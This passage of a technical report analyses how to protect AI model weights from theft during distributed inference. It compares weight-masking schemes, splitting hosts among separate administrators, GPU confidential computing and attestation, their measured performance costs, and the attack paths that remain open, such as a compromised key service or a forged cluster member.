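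The tests used two small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. With 32-bit weights, both models predicted text as well after 10,000 changes as before. With 16-bit weights, rounding errors eventually made them unusable unless the system kept a more precise copy of the weights on disk and applied the changes to that copy. For Llama, changing the weights every 30 seconds added about 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to GPU memory use.

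The researchers also combined Llama layers from different steps and tried to repair the resulting model by training it. It began no better than a random model, and training it to a set accuracy took at least 60% of the computation needed to reach that accuracy from scratch. But every boundary between layers was mismatched in this test. A model split across two hosts would have only one mismatched boundary, which would probably be much easier to repair.

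In another attack, the attacker compares the activations at one boundary at two different times. If the same input produced both, the later activations equal the earlier ones multiplied by the missing matrix, so the attacker can solve for that matrix. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the system sends inputs to different pipelines at random, and they propose checking for abnormal activations to catch attackers who insert false ones. But an attacker who was also a customer could repeat a long prompt, and its activations would look normal because they were genuine. The tests don't cover this case.

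The method also assumes that most participants are honest and that no attacker controls more than a small share of the machines. An ordinary company data centre doesn't meet these conditions, because one administrator may control every machine. An intruder who kept control of the first host while breaking into the others could copy every stage at the same moment, so the copied weights would fit together. With tensor parallelism, every worker would need to know every M, so one compromised worker could reveal them all.

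The researchers ran their experiments as simulations on a single machine and describe the protection as holding with high probability. Pluralis' *A Third Path* makes the stronger claim that "no participant can ever obtain a full weight set". The evidence doesn't support "ever", particularly for a group of participants who cooperate.

### Making the split a barrier

The formula for shared causes suggests that an operator with its own data centre should reduce what its hosts have in common before adding more hosts. The operator could split each instance's hosts into two groups with different administrators, credentials, schedulers and management networks. An intruder would then have to break into both groups to get all the weights from the hosts.

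This works only if each group holds the same part of the model everywhere. Suppose group A holds the first 128 experts of each layer in one instance and group B holds the other 128. If the two are swapped in another instance, each group has all the experts. The assignment must match across the prefill and decode pools too, since an intruder can combine weights from both. The operator would also have to stop the load balancer from moving experts between groups, and give each group access only to its own part of the checkpoint.

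Two groups might be too few for a mixture-of-experts model, because a thief with half the experts may have a usable model. With four groups, a thief who broke into one would get about a quarter of the experts. But every instance would depend on four sets of administrators, who would have to coordinate repairs and software updates. The groups could still share a flaw if they ran the same serving software.

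Guo and Tomlinson recommend "zero trust", which requires every user, device and program to continually prove that it has permission for what it does. This makes it harder for an attacker to move between hosts. They also claim that it prevents theft of the model even after an attacker compromises one component, but that can't be true if the component is a host with a complete copy. NIST accepted comments on their draft until 25 September 2026, so the final version may differ.

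Controls on staff and credentials can reduce the shared risk without a new building. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for protecting weights from organised criminals and insiders, designed for an organisation to introduce within six to twelve months. Separate networks and physical bandwidth limits are harder to add once a data centre is built. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that it is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes necessary, to include security features while designing and building the data centre.

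Workers in different groups have to keep exchanging activations, so the connections between groups matter as much as the groups themselves. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities designed to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. They would divide the system into partitions and use data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. Engineers would formally verify the protocols between partitions by proving mathematically that they behave as specified. The design also keeps features to a minimum, which leaves fewer places for the kind of flaw that let one worker run code in another.

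A data diode on the path for incoming prompts would stop an intruder from sending weights out that way. The service still needs an outbound path for its answers, so the operator would have to limit and check what passes through it.

RAND says such facilities could be built with proven technology, but recommends that developers and governments start with detailed designs and prototypes. The facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. Fixed software would especially hinder a commercial service that relies on updating often, moving GPUs between pools automatically, or loading weights into new instances from running ones.

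## Can encryption and attestation protect every holder and link?

Dividing a model's hosts among separate administrators limits how much of the model any one of them can take, but each can still read the weights on their own hosts. Confidential computing aims to prevent this. The operator runs the serving software in a confidential virtual machine, and the CPU encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system and hypervisor never have. Because the model runs on GPUs, the protection also has to cover each GPU and the links between them.

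### From one virtual machine to eight GPUs

Before giving a virtual machine any weights, the operator should verify which hardware and software it is running, a check called attestation. The steps below combine the account of GPU startup in Nertney and Mandakolathur's *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025) with the key-release rules in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* and in the white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

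1. The GPU starts in confidential mode and accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU's firmware agree on a secret key, which they use to encrypt what they send each other.
3. The main processor and each GPU produce signed reports on their identity, firmware and settings. The GPU signs with a private key built into the chip during manufacturing.
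4. The virtual machine sends the reports to a key service, together with a new public key. If the reports match known good values, the service uses the public key to encrypt the model's decryption key, so that only this virtual machine can read it.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory, encrypts them again for the GPU, and sends them over PCIe, the connection between the main processor and the GPU.

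Confidential mode also closes two ways to reach the weights without going through the operating system. The GPU lets the baseboard management controller read general information about the GPU's condition, but not customers' data. When the virtual machine shuts down, the software clears the GPU's state, so the next customer shouldn't find leftover weights.

The GPUs that share a model also exchange activations over NVLink. On the Hopper generation (H100 and H200), one virtual machine can have all eight GPUs in a host and the four switches that connect them, and attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches. However, NVIDIA left the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. On the newer Blackwell generation (B200 and B300), the hardware encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. This is a recent addition, as each confidential virtual machine was still limited to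 one B200 according to release notes from NVIDIA (2025).

Yin and Wang describe a different gap in Blackwell. The host's software sets up the switches, and a customer can check the GPUs but not that software or the routes it chooses. Encryption should keep misdirected traffic unreadable, but the host's operator could still interrupt traffic and perhaps observe how much data the GPUs exchange. In Yin and Wang's test, two virtual machines with two GPUs each shared the switches, and each saw only its own GPUs.

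### Does the GPU encrypt its own memory?

Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts a GPU's high-bandwidth memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) write in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the H100 does not encrypt this memory but its successor, the B100, does. They could not test the B100 because no cloud provider offered it in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid also describe weights in a B200's memory as encrypted, but they assumed the security and measured only performance. Yin and Wang say that confidential mode protects this memory with access rules that block outside reads, not encryption.

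NVIDIA's documents don't make clear whether the GPU encrypts its high-bandwidth memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys for "GPU memories" once, but never plainly say that the GPU encrypts it. According to the 2025 release notes, the RTX PRO 6000, another Blackwell GPU, encrypts traffic to its memory chips, but the notes contain no such statement about the B200. One physical reason to treat the two GPUs differently is that the RTX PRO 6000's memory is outside the processor's package, where someone could attach a probe more easily.

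In Yin and Wang's speed tests, a B300 in confidential mode did large matrix multiplications at 99.8% of its normal speed and ran a memory test at 91%. These results are consistent with unencrypted memory but don't prove it, because dedicated encryption hardware might be just as fast.

| Where the weights or activations are | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the confidential virtual machine | encrypted | encrypted |
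| PCIe, between main processor and GPU | encrypted | encrypted |
| High-bandwidth memory in the GPU's package | access rules, no encryption | access rules; sources disagree about encryption |
| NVLink, between GPUs in one virtual machine | unencrypted | encrypted |
| The GPU's arithmetic units | plaintext | plaintext |

Whether the memory is encrypted makes no difference against most intruders, because the access rules should stop a host administrator's software either way. Encryption would matter if someone found a flaw in those rules or read the memory chips directly.

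### Who can still read the weights?

Confidential computing doesn't reduce the number of plaintext weight holders, because the workers still compute on unencrypted weights. But it means that control of a host's operating system no longer gives access to every shard on that host.

An intruder inside the virtual machine keeps that access. Attestation verifies which software started but doesn't check it for flaws. If an operator had approved a version of LMDeploy with the pickle flaw described earlier, the virtual machine would pass attestation, and an attacker who exploited the flaw could run code inside it. An administrator who can log in to the virtual machine is also inside the protected area.

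Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend keeping the protected software small by removing unnecessary components. They also recommend letting all parties inspect the source code and using a build process that gives every party an identical program from the same code. Their design lets the program communicate only through one predefined channel. These measures are hard to apply to a serving system such as vLLM, which depends on PyTorch and many other packages and whose workers need connections for all-reduces, KV transfers and control messages.

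The key service is another target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud administrator account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, changes the key service's rules to give themselves access, and decrypts the whole model without accessing a GPU. Running the key service inside protected hardware would prevent this, and RAND's two strictest security levels effectively require it. But the developer would then have to build a secure key service, which the paper describes as difficult engineering.

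### Why two studies found such different costs

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company with an interest in low figures, but they controlled their comparison well by running each test with and without confidential mode on the same host, disks and B200 GPUs. The main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, and 32 simultaneous requests, each with 1,024 input and 2,048 output tokens.

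Confidential mode reduced throughput in this test by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. When outputs were 256 tokens long, the loss on eight GPUs rose to about 14%. With a small model on one GPU and unmodified SGLang, the loss was 34% to 39%.

Yin and Wang of Phala tested a B300 with vLLM's default settings. Dense models, which use all their weights for every token, lost 13% to 22% of their decoding throughput. Yin and Wang reported a loss of up to 25% for mixture-of-experts models, although one of their results is 27.6%.

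Most of the difference comes from software. After each decode step, the GPU has to send the chosen tokens to the main processor. Serving programs normally make this copy while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for the copy to finish, so the GPU sits idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the wait to a separate thread and made a few other changes. With these changes, the loss on one GPU was under 1% in a test with a larger model.

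Yin and Wang changed one vLLM setting so that the program no longer tried to overlap these steps. Throughput in confidential mode rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, about 1% less than with the same setting outside confidential mode. But a server without confidential mode reached 4,522 on vLLM's default setting, so an operator who adopted confidential mode with this fix would still lose about 9%. A further patch did better at high load, but Yin and Wang didn't repeat that test on the B300.

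The two studies disagree about which operation causes the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to start a calculation on the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In their test, vLLM issued about 185 of these commands per decode step, which adds about 2.2 milliseconds. Yin and Wang ruled out these commands in their test and traced nearly all of the slowdown to 1,138 small copies from the CPU to the GPU. The studies used different models and GPUs, so each explanation may be right for its own test. Most of the B300 results come from single runs.

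Encrypting NVLink reduced the bandwidth of direct copies between GPUs by 11% to 18% in Asad and Grunseid's tests, and software changes can't remove this slowdown. Prefill slows the most, because its all-reduces are large and the GPUs wait for them. Decode's all-reduces are small, and the time the GPU spends reading memory hides most of the delay. A longer answer therefore spreads the prefill delay over more tokens.

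| Test | Hardware | Software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, 2,048 output tokens | eight B200s | modified SGLang | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 2,048 output tokens | four B200s | modified SGLang | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 256 output tokens | eight B200s | modified SGLang | about 14% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 8-billion-parameter model | one B200 | standard SGLang | 34–39% |
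| Asad and Grunseid, 72-billion-parameter model | one B200 | modified SGLang | under 1% in most tests |
| Yin and Wang, dense models | B300 | default vLLM | 13–22% |
| Yin and Wang, mixture-of-experts models | B300 | default vLLM | 25–28% |
| NVIDIA, 397-billion-parameter model | B300s | modified SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model | one H100 | vLLM | 4–8% |

The performance lost to protection also gives operators a reason to concentrate the weights. Going from eight GPUs to four halved the loss in the main test and kept 94% of the throughput, but it doubled each GPU's share of the model. In another pair of tests, Asad and Grunseid lengthened the prompts from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The loss grew from 9% to 14.5% with attention split across two GPUs, but fell from 11% to 2% with data-parallel attention. The two tests used different models, so the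 layout may not be the only cause. If the result holds more generally, protection reduces performance least on long prompts when every GPU holds all the attention weights.

### When prefill and decode are on different hosts

All of these tests took place within one host. When prefill and decode run on separate hosts, each KV cache must move from one confidential virtual machine to another. Ordinary deployments send it directly between the GPUs' memories by RDMA, a feature NVIDIA calls GPUDirect RDMA. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, and NVIDIA also lists the feature as incompatible.

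The cache must therefore take a longer route. The prefill GPU encrypts the cache and sends it to the prefill virtual machine, which decrypts it and encrypts it again for the network. The decode virtual machine decrypts it on arrival, then encrypts it again for its own GPU. Both virtual machines now have the customer's cache in host memory, in a form that their own software can read.

Chrapek and colleagues cite a rate of 3 GB per second for data that takes this kind of route between H100 machines, compared with 40 GB per second on ordinary ones. The 3.3 GB cache of a 10,000-token prompt would take about 1.1 seconds to send instead of 0.08. Newer machines may be faster. Yin and Wang measured 11 to 12 GB per second between a virtual machine and one B300. If eight GPUs each handled an eighth of the cache at that speed, the copying at each end would take about 0.04 seconds. The network would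 then probably be the bottleneck, particularly because encrypting its traffic can be slow. Chrapek and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 90% for IPsec, a common encryption method.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure serving across hosts. In the closest available test, Yin and Wang loaded stored KV caches from host memory into a B300. Confidential mode increased the delay before the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds, but the change to vLLM's scheduling reduced it to 413. Much of the added delay in receiving a cache may therefore be avoidable. However, the test used a model with only three billion parameters and did not send caches over a network.

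Separating prefill from decode would also change where NVLink encryption reduces performance. A prefill pool does only the work that encryption slows most, so with tensor parallelism its performance loss might be closer to the 14% for short outputs than to the 3% in the main test.

Tensor parallelism across hosts looks even less practical. The earlier 80-layer model needs 160 all-reduces per token, and each result would have to go through the main processor to reach the GPU. Asad and Grunseid's measurements imply about 35 microseconds for a small copy, while Yin and Wang estimate a setup time of about 330 microseconds. These copies would add between 6 and 53 milliseconds to every token, before any network delay. A pipeline between two hosts would need only one such transfer per pass.

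The block on RDMA does improve security by ruling out R-Fork's RDMA method, which is one way for an intruder to copy weights from machines they haven't entered. But loading weights the usual way is slow in confidential mode. A 59 GiB model took 287 seconds to load on a B300 with vLLM's default method, although Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for confidential mode.

### TDISP and protected racks

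A standard called TDISP could restore direct transfers. It lets a confidential virtual machine bring a device such as a GPU inside its protected boundary, while a related standard, IDE, encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. The GPU could then exchange data with the virtual machine without a shared buffer. The CPU and GPU must both support TDISP, and any PCIe switch between them must support IDE. For direct RDMA, the network card would also need to support TDISP.

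Nertney and Mandakolathur described this in 2025 as a future option for the B200. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that their system still lacked the necessary hardware and driver support.

TDISP protects the connections inside a host. The operator would still have to encrypt the network between hosts and check which machine is at the other end. Direct RDMA would also bring back the risk of stolen remote keys.

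An operator could also avoid the network by making the protected area large enough. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as a single security domain connected by NVLink. This claim comes from a product description rather than a test, but if the rack works as described, it could hold small prefill and decode pools and send KV caches between them over NVLink. DeepSeek's 32-GPU prefill instance from early 2025 would fit in one rack, but its 144-GPU decode instance would need two, with a protected link between them.

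### Attesting a group of hosts

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper treats the accelerator as a single device attached to a host and puts the security of connections between accelerators "beyond the scope of this document". Its design explains how one virtual machine can prove itself to a key service, but not how the machines that share a model should check one another. The largest models depend on those checks because they need many GPUs.

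The same exchange could work between hosts. Each would send the other a signed report containing a new public key, check the report it received, and use the keys to set up an encrypted connection. In DeepSeek's layout, one prefill and one decode instance together have 22 hosts, or 231 possible pairs. Alternatively, each host could send its report once to a central service and receive a certificate that the other hosts accept. This takes only 22 checks, but anyone who controls the service can admit their own machines.

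The certificate has to identify the service a host belongs to as well as its software version, because two customers of the same cloud company might run identical copies of vLLM. It should also state the host's role, since a decode worker needs KV caches from the prefill pool but has no reason to read that pool's weights. Operators who automatically add hosts or move GPUs between pools would have to issue new certificates each time.

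Splitting the model limits what each host can decrypt only if the operator gives each host a key that opens just its own part. With such keys, a host in DeepSeek's prefill instance can decrypt at most about 30% of the model. If one key opens the whole checkpoint, any host that passes attestation can decrypt the complete model, even if its GPUs need only a small part.

### What one false member could receive

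Attestation works only if the private keys that sign the reports stay secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the service provider responsible for this, because anyone with such a key could forge a report. An attacker who extracted the keys from one protected machine could make an ordinary server look like a protected one. That server could run any software the attacker chose, and its owner could read all its memory.

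What the attacker received would depend on the role the server claimed:

- As a new member of an instance, it would get the key to its shard, or to the whole model if the operator uses a single key. With tensor parallelism, it would also see the hidden states of every request.
- As a new instance that loads its weights from a running one, it would get a complete copy.
- As a decode worker, it would receive the KV caches of the customers assigned to it. It would also have weights, which the attacker could use to turn the caches back into text.

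Encrypting the links would not prevent this, because the other hosts would encrypt the data for the false member. If the operator accepted reports from any genuine chip, the attacker could buy a server, extract its keys, and then need only a network connection to the service. An operator can make this harder by accepting reports only from a list of its own devices, since the attacker would then have to extract the keys from one of them.

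NVIDIA promises only limited protection against someone with physical access. It aims to stop attackers from reading data by probing the PCIe and memory connections, but Nertney and Mandakolathur place "sophisticated physical attacks" outside the threat model. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two strictest levels call for protected environments with defences against physical attacks. A GPU that meets NVIDIA's goals may therefore fall short of those levels unless the operator also controls who can get near it.

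Hopper's eight-GPU mode also cannot replace its encryption keys while a virtual machine is running, so the operator has to restart the virtual machine to get new ones. NVIDIA warns in its release notes that a sophisticated attacker with physical or administrator access could record the encrypted traffic and try to break it.

To limit the damage from a forged report, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest logging every use of the key service. For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline except when an instance needs to decrypt its weights. This is practical if the operator rarely starts new instances. An operator that adds and removes instances throughout the day has to keep the key service available most of the time, including when a false member requests a key.
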